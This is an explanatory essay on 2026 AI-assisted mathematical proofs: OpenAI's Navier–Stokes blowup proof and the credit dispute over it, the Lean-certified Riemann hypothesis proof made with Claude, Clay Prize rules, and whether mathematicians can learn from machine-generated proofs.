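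With the vortex alone, the terms of the equation don't cancel in a ring around the core, and balancing them would take a force that becomes infinite. OpenAI's proof adds rapid ripples there. The velocity of a ripple averages to zero, but the momentum it carries depends on products of velocities, which need not average to zero. For example, the numbers 1 and −1 average 0, but their squares average 1. Two families of ripples in the right proportions carry momentum that cancels the imbalance on average. Further corrections deal with what remains, so the force is smooth even at the moment of blowup.

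### Which question did OpenAI answer?

Fefferman's description of the problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. Statement A is that a fluid in infinite space always keeps flowing smoothly if it starts smoothly and no outside force acts on it. Statement C is that for some smooth start and some smooth force, no smooth solution lasts forever. OpenAI proved C and its periodic version, D.

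A and C could both be true, if fluids can break down only when something pushes them. But if A is false then C must be true, because zero counts as a smooth force. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and would never move without the force, so the proof solves the problem as written but leaves A open.

Many experts had been thinking mainly about statement A, which has no external force. *Scientific American* reported that most of them leave the force out of the equations because they assume it doesn't affect whether a blowup can happen. It added that some might now say OpenAI had found a loophole. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the version with a force as less interesting and probably much easier.

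Calling the force a loophole seems unfair, because Fefferman included it deliberately to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem. The force also has to be smooth and fade at large distances, so nobody can solve the problem by pushing the fluid infinitely hard. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled that someone had solved it. In November, Lei and Ren (2026) showed in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* that the force can be arbitrarily weak, provided the fluid is already moving at the start. They begin shortly before the blowup and rescale the flow. But the force is still not zero, so the experts were right that a more basic question remained.

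### Blowups without a force

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, which disproves statement A. On the same day, they and Matei Coiculescu released a proof for the Euler equations. Both proofs have Lean versions. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the new results by how well people had digested them. He put the Euler proof first because it was written for people to read. He called the Navier–Stokes paper technically readable, with a broadly clear strategy, but thought it needed more work to become a properly written proof.

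The Navier–Stokes proof follows a route that Tao says experts had expected. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. For example, each time the time left before the flow blows up falls to a quarter of its previous value, the same pattern might reappear half as wide and twice as fast. The proof then shows that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out the most natural flows that shrink continuously without changing shape, but their results don't apply to a flow that returns to the same shape only at intervals.

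The two Navier–Stokes blowups are of different types. In the blowup without a force, the speed grows in proportion to 1 divided by the square root of the time left before the blowup, which experts call Type I. OpenAI's vortex speeds up slightly faster, which makes it Type II. We now know that the equations allow both types, though Type II is so far known only with a force.

The Euler paper is more informative about method. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026), in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, use a cascade of waves, following Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. They explain that each wave must both grow strong and turn to a suitable angle before it can amplify the next one, and that the same flow causes both.

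Without a force to absorb the errors, the November paper has to correct the flow by changing its starting velocity. The flow can amplify even a small change at the start until it grows out of control, so the proof specifies where each particle of fluid should end up and works out the starting velocity that takes it there. OpenAI had already proved in September that an Euler blowup can happen without a force, so the November paper mostly added an account of how it can happen.

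### What people learned, and when

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that solving such problems is "only a proxy goal" for developing understanding, and that without understanding, even the Navier–Stokes problem matters far less to mathematics than the popular media sometimes suggest. He also described a blowup as widely expected, both with and without a force. Córdoba remembers that nobody believed in one ten years ago, but opinion had shifted by September 2026, so the result was not much of a surprise. It also has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast.

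Two weeks after the announcement, NPR ran the headline *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026). Mathematicians said they weren't learning much from the solution. Scott Armstrong and Timothy Gowers were more hopeful. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), they expected that people would need some weeks to understand the proof, and that understanding would now come after the proof instead of before it.

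Some of the first follow-up work required little understanding of OpenAI's proof. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) start with any smooth flow, make the fluid still in a small region, and insert a shrunken copy of OpenAI's vortex there. The two flows don't affect each other, so the combined flow blows up. This shows that near any smooth force there is another that produces a blowup from the same starting velocity, as long as "near" isn't defined too strictly. The construction requires knowing that OpenAI's vortex exists and fits inside a bounded region, but not why it blows up.

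Lei and Ren did the most to explain the proof. Their Part I, which appeared in September, is a readable account of how to build the vortex. They claimed no original contribution, though they added a simpler model that makes the core clearer. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) covers the ripples. Part I alone is longer than OpenAI's whole 166-page manuscript.

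By 27 November, mathematicians understood OpenAI's proof well enough to simplify it. Their version removes several stages of the construction and replaces an infinite series of corrections to the vortex with a finite procedure. They name two ideas they kept from the original.

- Five totals, such as the overall amount of flow along the axis, have to come out right. If they do, you can alter the vortex in one place without disturbing it further out.
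- The imbalance around the core has to point in a direction that the two families of ripples can reach together. You can use more or less of each family, but never a negative amount, so only some directions are possible. The surrounding flow must also be unstable enough for the ripples to grow.

Lei and Ren's simplification is strong evidence of learning, because people who had only copied the argument could not have told which parts were unnecessary. The mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code also matters less now that readers have another written proof. But Lei and Ren specialize in these equations, and the simplified version is still more than 100 pages long, so their work doesn't show that mathematicians in general understand the blowup.

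Other researchers have begun to use OpenAI's flow as a test case. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) contains a theorem about one possible kind of blowup. The day after the paper appeared, Ren asked whether OpenAI's solution met one of the theorem's conditions. It didn't, and the paper now includes a related theorem that allows a force.

Laín-Sanclemente gave seminars on layer cascades in New York, Chicago, Princeton and Bonn in the autumn, and published the notes because people asked for them. The notes mainly cover joint work with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which also settled an open question about two-dimensional fluids of varying density. OpenAI appears only in a list of those who have used the method. The AI proofs may have made more people want to learn the method, but the seminars taught largely human work.

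So Fefferman's prediction was roughly right, although one of the deep ideas, the cascade, came before the solution. OpenAI's agents, or the company's later proof-writing, supplied at least the two ideas that Lei and Ren kept. So far people have applied the new methods mainly to the same equations and their close relatives, and after less than three months it is too early to say whether the methods will be useful elsewhere.

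### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI focused on the version with a force only after hearing about his and Alpöge's work. The pair had been using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and thought their prompts were private. By Buckmaster's account, Bubeck told him the model had not looked at these prompts, but Bubeck would not say whether it had been trained on user data. Buckmaster said he was not accusing anyone of using the pair's data, and that he did not know whether anyone had.

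OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. At a press briefing, Bubeck said, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. In its written account, however, OpenAI said it was unlikely, but that it could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

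OpenAI's agents could have reached the same approach without any private information. Statements C and D are in the official description, OpenAI says it gave all four statements to its agents, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public. The similarity between the methods therefore doesn't show whether the pair's data played a part, and only OpenAI's training records could show that.

OpenAI says it began the whole effort because of a rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They had not solved it at that point, but merely hearing that a famous problem has been solved can persuade a company to spend millions of dollars on it.

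The two sides also disagree about what happened next. OpenAI says it offered to publish at the same time as the pair and recognise their priority. Buckmaster says the company offered him sole authorship of a Navier–Stokes paper that would credit its model, and that it wanted to leave out Alpöge, who works for a competitor. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to prove the Euler blowup with a smooth force.

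Both teams owed much to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. OpenAI's manuscript lists only the company as author. In *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous Belgian researcher objects that this makes it impossible to tell which contributions came from earlier work, OpenAI's staff or the agents.

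### Is it safe to share an unfinished idea?

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) linked the dispute to the wider question of whether researchers can trust AI companies' tools with unpublished work. Mathematicians who keep an idea from rivals may still type it into software made by a company that competes with them. Even if OpenAI used none of Buckmaster's work, others may now hesitate to share unpublished ideas with these tools.

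The clearest harm so far was that the pair published their proofs before making them as readable as they had planned, because they learned that OpenAI had heard about their work. Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop".

There is less evidence that people stopped talking to one another. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call, and Tao found this a refreshing change from communicating through AI. Laín-Sanclemente's seminars and Lei and Ren's papers came after the dispute. But all of these exchanges were about results that had already appeared, and the people most worried about losing an unfinished idea to someone else are the least likely to say so in public.

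### OpenAI and the million dollars

OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the Millennium Prize. The statement may have little practical effect, because nobody can apply for the prize and the Clay Institute decides which solutions to consider.

The Clay Mathematics Institute responded on 11 September with its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026). It said the problem had "apparently been settled" and hoped for "waves of new human understanding" as people analysed the work. It promised updates but described its process as "deliberately unhurried", and did not say whether a proof with a force would qualify. Its rules require a solution to the problem as officially described, and both OpenAI's proof and the November proof without a force provide one. The institute could also use its clause on earlier insights to give Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa a share of the credit or the money.

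## Why has the proof of the Riemann hypothesis not yet earned the prize?

The Clay Institute can't pay anyone for the Riemann hypothesis yet, because its rules require a refereed publication followed by a wait of at least two years. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as computer code, with no paper to referee. Once the proof meets those requirements, the institute will have to decide whether a proof counts as accepted if nobody understands it, and whom to pay when an AI model did much of the work.

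### What Alpöge released

Alpöge worked with an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of Lean files. The archive's 17 million lines contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, according to Maier, but no comments, which programmers normally use to explain in plain words what code is for.

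The code ends in five main theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and another is the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and govern the primes in arithmetic progressions, such as the primes ending in 7. Alpöge called the latter the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland notes that the proof covers only Dirichlet L-functions, whereas mathematicians often use that name for a claim about a much larger family of functions.

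Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof. The result does not depend on trusting Claude, because the kernels check the proof and anyone can rerun them. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same proof file. One of the verified kernels, con-leche, checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

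Alpöge and Claude also drafted a version in ordinary prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge decided not to publish it. At two minutes a page and eight hours a day, reading it would take almost three years. Alpöge admits he has not mastered large parts of the argument. In late November, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

Volunteers have already used the theorem to prove Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be. For every whole number n above 5,040, the sum is less than about 1.781 × n × log(log n). The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,900. An existing formal proof showed that the Riemann hypothesis implies the inequality. The volunteers joined it to the formal proof of the hypothesis, and nobody had to understand Alpöge's argument to do so.

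### Counting with repeated zeros

Alpöge has described his method only in fragments. According to Maier's summary, it derives from the work of Sergei Stepanov, who found a way to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for finite number systems.

In such a system you keep only the remainders after dividing by some prime p. If p is 5, eight pairs of remainders satisfy the equation y² = x³ + x + 1. One is x = 2 and y = 1, because 2³ + 2 + 1 is 11, which leaves a remainder of 1. You would expect about p solutions, and the finite version of the hypothesis guarantees that the count for an equation like this one differs from p by at most 2√p. For a prime near a million, that is about 2,000. The original hypothesis puts a similar square-root limit on the error in counting primes.

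Stepanov's method counts the solutions indirectly, by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each one. The polynomial x − 3 has a single zero at 3, while (x − 3)² has a double zero there. A polynomial whose highest power is 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

This is hard to copy for the ordinary primes because a repeated zero has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. You can detect a repeated zero of a polynomial by differentiating it, but it is unclear what differentiating a whole number would mean.

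Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another with a different kind of symmetry. The length of the chain must grow in proportion to the square root of how far you count, so studying the primes up to a million would take roughly 1,000 lifts.

From a very early look, Tao thought the rest of the argument relied on the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio described it as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of news about AI and science. So number theorists have a clue about the central idea, but they could not rebuild the proof from it.

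Claude had already tried and failed once to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but that attempt produced a smaller new result, which Anthropic announced in August 2026. Claude wrote it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it, so Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman went through the work. Another member of staff, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on a Lean version. It is unclear whether the full proof uses anything from the August result. Alpöge's timeline for the proof begins on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

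### The other proof announced that day

A few hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil (2026), the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted another proposed proof in *Hurried Announcement*. The draft, *The Music of the Primes* by Alessandro Masullo, is 940 pages long according to Torres. It is a separate attempt, though it is easy to mistake for a readable version of Alpöge's proof. Vakil described it as "all human, with no AI".

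Brian Conrad, Masullo's doctoral supervisor, had been studying the draft for months and thought it looked good so far. Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it before announcing anything. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

A number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) was sceptical in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, mainly because of rumours around 2017 that Masullo had claimed to prove several other famous conjectures. Persiflage had never met Masullo and warned readers not to give much weight to this. Persiflage also put little trust in the AI reports, since ChatGPT often presents an easily fixed error as a serious one. Until specialists have examined the reported problems, nobody can learn from the draft why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

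### What the institute wrote in December

On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement of the proof "a moment of enormous historic significance", but didn't say whether or when it would award the prize. It expected an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" and looked forward to celebrating the insights people would gain on the way.

The word "required" matters most here because, under the published rules, a proof needs only general acceptance. The institute's phrase about acceptance flowing from understanding might only describe how mathematicians have usually come to accept a proof, or it might mean that acceptance doesn't count unless it comes from understanding. The word "required" supports the stricter interpretation, as does the end of the statement, where the institute looks forward to people understanding the Riemann hypothesis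 and doesn't mention the publication of a paper.

The institute didn't announce any change to its rules. It acknowledged that it had written them when computers and formal proofs were much less advanced, but insisted that the principles behind them were still valid. It may not need to change the rules to require that a proof be understood, since it decides for itself what counts as general acceptance.

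The institute also said the prizes were meant to show the public that mathematics still has important unsolved problems, to emphasise the value of working on the hardest ones, and to recognise achievements of historic magnitude. An award for the Riemann proof would serve the last purpose, since the institute had just called the announcement historic. But it added that it had meant the problems to focus the struggle "to deepen our human understanding of mathematics", and a prize for code that nobody can follow would do little to deepen that understanding.

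Martin Bridson, the institute's president, was less definite when he spoke to the BBC. Forshaw quotes him as saying that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that discussions were continuing. "We haven't decided," he said. So the December statement does not settle whether the proof has to be understood before anyone can be paid.

### Taking the rules one at a time

The proof must first be published in a qualifying outlet, and an archive on Alpöge's own website is not one. No referee could read 17 million lines of code. Alpöge plans to write a proper account, though one by somebody else might suffice, as Morgan and Tian's book did for the Poincaré conjecture.

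A journal could also publish a short paper that explains what the code proves and how people checked it. Journals for this kind of work already exist, such as the *Annals of Formalized Mathematics*, which published *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* in 2025. The rules call for experts to verify the solution, and running several kernels is more reliable than asking two or three people to read a long argument. But the institute would have to agree that checking the code counts as refereeing the proof, and the December statement gives little reason to expect that.

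The two-year wait begins at publication, not at the announcement. Even if a journal had published the proof on 20 November 2026, the institute could not have awarded the prize before November 2028. If Alpöge takes a year to write his account and a journal takes another year to referee it, the wait will last until November 2030.

The next requirement is general acceptance. In *We are materially and tactically in a bad position*, a blog post written on the day of the release, Chu (2026) argued that Lean certificates alone can't be trusted and that the real test is extensive peer review. Chu thought this would be nearly impossible without a readable text of reasonable length. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered the worry about correctness a day later. Chu is still right that nobody can review the argument in the ordinary way, but people no longer need to review it that way to know that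 the theorem is true.

Mathematicians have already largely accepted the result. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything being "fishy" was about zero. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) called the proof perhaps the most momentous event in the history of modern mathematics. By the end of a two-year wait, number theorists will probably have published many papers that rely on the theorem, and it would be strange to call it unaccepted when specialists routinely build on it.

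One reader of Persiflage's blog compared the proof with the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Mathematicians accept that theorem even though nobody understands the whole of its proof either, so acceptance doesn't require one person to understand everything. But the people who wrote each part of the classification understood that part, while there may be large parts of the Riemann proof that nobody has ever understood.

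### Who would get the money?

The prize rules don't mention machines, and no one has suggested awarding the prize to Claude. After OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, remarked that the institute "can't give an AI the prize" and imagined it going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead.

Alpöge is the obvious candidate for the Riemann hypothesis prize. By his own account, he combined two ideas in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right version of the real problem, after which Claude far outpaced him. Quanta Magazine, as summarised by Torres, contrasted his long, expert guidance of Claude with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. This suggests that Alpöge did more than enter a prompt. But he also had an unreleased model and plenty of computing power, and Persiflage couldn't tell how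 much of his success came from skill rather than these advantages.

Persiflage thinks Alpöge isn't claiming credit for the proof in the traditional sense. Borrowing an image from Daniel Litt, Persiflage compared him to someone who finds a book containing the proof in an infinite library and takes it off the shelf. After a reader objected, Persiflage agreed that the comparison made Alpöge sound too passive, and admitted to not knowing how to judge the achievement. The comparison also leaves out the main difficulty. Almost every book in such a library is nonsense, so finding the right one could take as much skill as writing it.

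Conrad was much harsher, telling the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage asked whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash instead. That isn't quite fair to Conrad, since Alpöge could have kept the proof private until he understood it. But this might have taken years, during which number theorists would have worked without knowing that the hypothesis was true. Some people also suspected a commercial motive, because the release came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge denied this. Neither dispute affects his eligibility, because the rules don't require a solver to understand the whole solution or have pure motives.

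The only precedent is the award to Perelman alone, without Hamilton. On that basis, Alpöge should receive the prize if directing an AI model counts as completing a proof. The institute could instead share the money with earlier contributors, but if the proof really uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years, it would be hard to decide whom to include.

If Masullo repairs his draft and a journal publishes it before any account of Alpöge's proof, the Clay Institute's publication rule would favour Masullo for the first refereed solution, while the priority rule would favour Alpöge for the first correct one. The problems reported in the draft make this unlikely, but the possibility shows how poorly the rules suit a proof that mathematicians can trust before anyone has written it down.

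### Is the delay justified?

The delay was mainly a precaution against error when people had to check proofs by hand, but nobody can reasonably defend it on that basis now. The best argument for it today is that credit is easier to assign once people understand a proof. Alpöge expects others to simplify his proof massively. If they do, some of what he and Claude contributed may prove unnecessary, and an older idea that nobody has noticed may prove essential. A committee that met today would have to rely almost entirely on Alpöge's description of who did what.

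The delay also gives people a reason to write a readable account of the proof, since this is the surest way to meet the publication rule. But the incentive is weak for anyone except Alpöge. Kleiner, Lott, Morgan and Tian explained Perelman's proof and received no share of the prize he was offered.

On the other side, the institute asked whether the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, and the answer is now known to be yes. Its founders deliberately chose simple questions and could have asked for an explanation if they had wanted one. Persiflage tells students that understanding is the goal of mathematics, but still writes "Now the work on RH can begin," treating the proof as finished and the understanding as what comes next.

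Requiring understanding would also be hard to do fairly. The institute hasn't said whether one person would have to understand the proof, or ten, or most number theorists, or how their understanding would be tested. Alpöge released his proof under rules that don't mention understanding, so he could reasonably object if the institute made it a condition afterwards.

Both sides can accept the same timetable for now, because the institute can't pay before the end of 2028. They will disagree in earnest only if a journal publishes some account of the proof, two years pass, everybody relies on the theorem and still nobody can explain it. In that case the institute should pay, because the solution would have met every published condition. If the institute wants future winners to provide understanding as well, it can add that to the rules for the four problems still open.

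## Can people draw understanding from a machine's proof afterwards?

Mathematicians have already extracted ideas from some machine proofs, in one case within weeks, but nobody can yet explain the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They have done best with short proofs that a specialist had a strong reason to study. The main obstacle is a shortage of people to study the proofs. In 2026 machines produced far more proofs than specialists had time to read, and mathematicians earn little credit for explaining a theorem they didn't prove.

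### Generating, verifying and digesting a proof

Terence Tao divides the work on a proof into generating it, verifying it and digesting it. Digesting a correct proof means turning it into something people understand, can teach and can reuse. This requires finding out which steps are essential, replacing clumsy definitions with better ones and trying the method on other problems. It can take a long time. In 1737 Euler presented a proof that there are infinitely many primes, and Dirichlet adapted it a century later.

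In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao compares AI and formal proofs to the arrival of the car. Cars were faster, but they clogged roads built for people and horses, and the new highways brought urban sprawl. At the time, Tao saw verification as the bottleneck. Lean has since made checking proofs much faster, so the bottleneck is now understanding them.

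Suppose, for illustration, that a proof used to take three years to find, one year to check and five years to digest. If machines cut the first two stages to a week, the whole process drops from nine years to just over five. If machines also produce 50 such proofs a year and specialists can digest only ten, the backlog of undigested proofs grows by 40 a year.

Benjamin Collas (2026) explains in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the last stage is hard to speed up because mathematicians have to agree on which definitions and methods should become standard, and a faster computer doesn't make them agree any sooner. But AI can help each person learn enough to join the discussion. Collas quotes a slide from Tao's public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, in which Tao predicts a move "from an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance" unless policy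 and culture change.

### A new idea about primitive sets

In April 2026 an amateur using ChatGPT solved a problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1966. According to Nature, the problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no number evenly divides another. The numbers 6, 10 and 15 form a primitive set, and so do the primes.

Erdős measured the size of such a set by adding up 1/(a × log a) for every number a in it. The total is about 0.16 for 6, 10 and 15, and about 1.64 for the primes. Jared Lichtman proved in 2022 that no primitive set has a larger total than the primes. ChatGPT's proof answers the 1966 question by showing that the total can't be noticeably more than 1 if every number in the set is very large.

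People who had tried the problem usually began by restating it in terms of probability. ChatGPT did not, yet Tao found a link between numbers and probability implicit in its solution. A small example shows how the two subjects can be connected. Start at 30, divide by one of its prime factors chosen at random, and repeat until you reach 1. Each number you reach divides all the earlier ones, so you can reach at most one member of any primitive set (a set in which no number divides another). The chances of reaching each member therefore add up to at most 1. For the set of 6, 10 and 15, each chance is one third.

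ChatGPT's own text was hard to follow, and Lichtman said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026) that an expert had to sift through it to understand it. He and Tao then shortened the proof to bring out the key idea, and they already see other problems where that idea might work. Lichtman had suspected since graduate school that several questions of this kind were related, and the new method supports his hunch.

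In this case people took a method from a machine's proof, improved it and began looking for other uses. Tao still thought it was too early to judge the method's long-term significance. The proof was also unusually easy to understand, because one of the world's experts on primitive sets could read it and wanted to.

### Spanning trees in linear time

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect a set of places. Suppose you can build roads between four towns at these costs: A to B for 1, B to C for 2, A to C for 3, C to D for 4 and B to D for 5. A simple method is to consider the roads from cheapest to most expensive and build each one unless its two towns are already connected. You build the roads costing 1 and 2, skip the one costing 3, and finish with the one costing 4, for a total of 7.

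This method requires sorting the roads by cost, which takes nearly 20 million comparisons for a million roads. Computer scientists wanted an algorithm that runs in linear time, meaning that doubling the number of roads only about doubles the running time. They found one in 1995, but it makes random choices. The best method without random choices exceeded linear time by a factor of at most 4 for any network anyone could build. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that closing this gap had been a huge open problem for decades.

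*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, 2026) closed the problem on 23 November. Aaronson quotes the researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

The old gap hardly mattered in practice, so the new algorithm is valuable mainly for settling the question and for whatever ideas it contains. Khanna, Putterman and Song began working to understand those ideas before they published, whereas Alpöge released the Riemann code first and left the explanation for later. If everyone who prompts a model tried to understand its ideas before publishing, other specialists would have much less to work out.

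Two days later, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path and Minimum Cut, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026) presented faster ways to find the shortest routes through a network and the minimum cut that splits it in two. The paper lists linear-time spanning trees among the tools for the cutting algorithm and cites both the 1995 method and the new one. Gholami and Hajiaghayi needed a fast way to find the trees, and they could use the result without knowing why it works. It is too early to know whether anyone will reuse the ideas behind it.

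### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying square ones. With the method taught in school, doubling the side length makes the work 8 times as great. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that makes it only 7 times as great. In general, the work grows in proportion to a power of the side length, and the exponent is 3 for the school method and about 2.81 for Strassen's.

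In October 2026, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, which means that doubling the sides multiplies the work by about 4.8. On 24 November it added a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that the true value was 2. He was even more surprised that anyone could prove the exponent must be above 2, because he had never expected that to be much easier than settling P versus NP.

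Anyone who was trying to get the exponent down to 2 can now stop, whether or not they understand the November proof. The October method has also led to new work. According to Maier, outside researchers have since re-proved that an exponent of 9/4 is possible. They had a great advantage over everyone who tried before October because they knew it could be done.

A second proof can come from people who have absorbed the ideas in the first, or from another AI system set to prove the same result. The re-proof is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than Lei and Ren's work on Navier–Stokes, which identified unnecessary parts of OpenAI's argument. The re-proof does show that people outside the company could reuse at least the answer.

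### Valid steps without a reason

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, started a project called First Proof, releasing ten research questions to test what AI systems could do. The number theorist Daniel Litt estimated that the systems had solved between six and eight of them across all attempts.

David Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* quotes Litt, who found many of the machines' correct solutions very hard to learn from. You can usually identify the main ideas and obstacles in a person's solution, but in the machines' solutions they were often completely unclear. People also tend to invent useful objects and terms as they write, "while the models usually just plow ahead".

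Nikhil Srivastava, one of the eleven, compared a correct AI proof with a proof that he and his students had found. Theirs makes one big jump, restating the problem in terms of a different kind of mathematical object, and the rest seems inevitable. The AI's proof is a series of reasonable steps with no apparent motive. According to Orzel, in *Beauty Is a Trap?*, Srivastava said he was "repulsed" by it. People already had a better proof, so they had little reason to work through the machine's, and they don't seem to have reused anything from it.

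Some of these faults were temporary. By August, Collas reports, First Proof had experts refereeing solutions for exposition as well as correctness, and AI systems had solved seven of ten problems at publishable quality. Each solution cost between $10 and $1,000 in computing. Litt's broader complaint has lasted longer. According to the summary of a September podcast (Li and Litt, 2026, in *Daniel Litt*), he was impressed by some of the AI results but still found the models weak at building theories and choosing the right questions.

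### A formal proof that nobody wanted to tidy

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement of equal spheres is densest in eight-dimensional space, and she and four colleagues soon did the same for 24 dimensions. This work won her a Fields Medal in 2022. Her eight-dimensional proof is short, unlike Hales's proof for ordinary space. It uses one cleverly constructed function to show that no arrangement can be denser.

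Mathematicians using Lean had been working for years on a formal version. In early 2026 the startup Math Inc announced that its AI system had finished a formal version for both dimensions, in about 200,000 lines. Bessis says the company built on the mathematicians' earlier work and then went silent until the announcement. This angered much of the Lean community.

Besides certifying a theorem that experts already believed, the group had wanted to add definitions and lemmas to Mathlib for other people to use. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls this canonization, turning a one-off formal proof into general, reusable library code. For example, a proof about eight-dimensional spheres might need the volume of an eight-dimensional ball. A one-off proof can establish just that number, but a library needs a formula for every dimension, using the same definition of volume as the rest of the library.

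The group could reuse very little of Math Inc's code, even though the company had reused the group's work. Bessis describes the code as an "orphaned" blob that no sensible person would merge into Mathlib. Anyone who tidied it would do most of the remaining work after the company had taken the credit for being first. Patrick Massot, an expert on formal proofs, warned that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to choose less glamorous projects.

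This resembles Thurston proving theorems about foliations faster than others could absorb them. But Massot's warning may be too pessimistic for famous new theorems. Lei and Ren spent the autumn explaining the Navier–Stokes blowup even though OpenAI had already taken the credit for it. The incentive to explain the machine's proof is weaker for sphere packing, because experts understood Viazovska's proof long before the formal version existed. Anyone who tidies the code will therefore mainly improve a library.

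Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into a readable part and an unreadable part, which he calls Mathslop. As a worst case, he imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, though he didn't expect exactly this to happen. Alpöge's proof arrived within that year and was more than eight times as long.

### 722 papers at once

The shortage of people to read machine proofs became obvious in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 papers. It did so on the advice of a group that included Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 major results among the papers. A day after their publication, it seemed to him that people had understood almost none of the proofs.

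One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many problems, such as finding the best way to divide a network, it is hard to compute even approximate answers slightly better than those today's methods give. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her, so few people could have been better prepared to read one. On the first night she texted him that the proof felt like the work of someone "on psychedelics" and that it mentioned a lot of earlier research without explaining its purpose. The result has a Lean certificate, so her only difficulty was understanding the proof.

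If one specialist needed only two weeks for each paper, reading all 722 would take about 28 years. Many people can share the work, but a number theorist can't easily take over a paper on networks, and some subjects have only a few experts.

Human authors using AI tools also add to the number of papers. On 1 October arXiv, the website where most mathematicians post papers before publication, limited each person to two submissions a month. Its notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap. Monthly submissions in all subjects had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers of narrow scope. Times Higher Education reported that the monthly total rose again in October, to 42,152.

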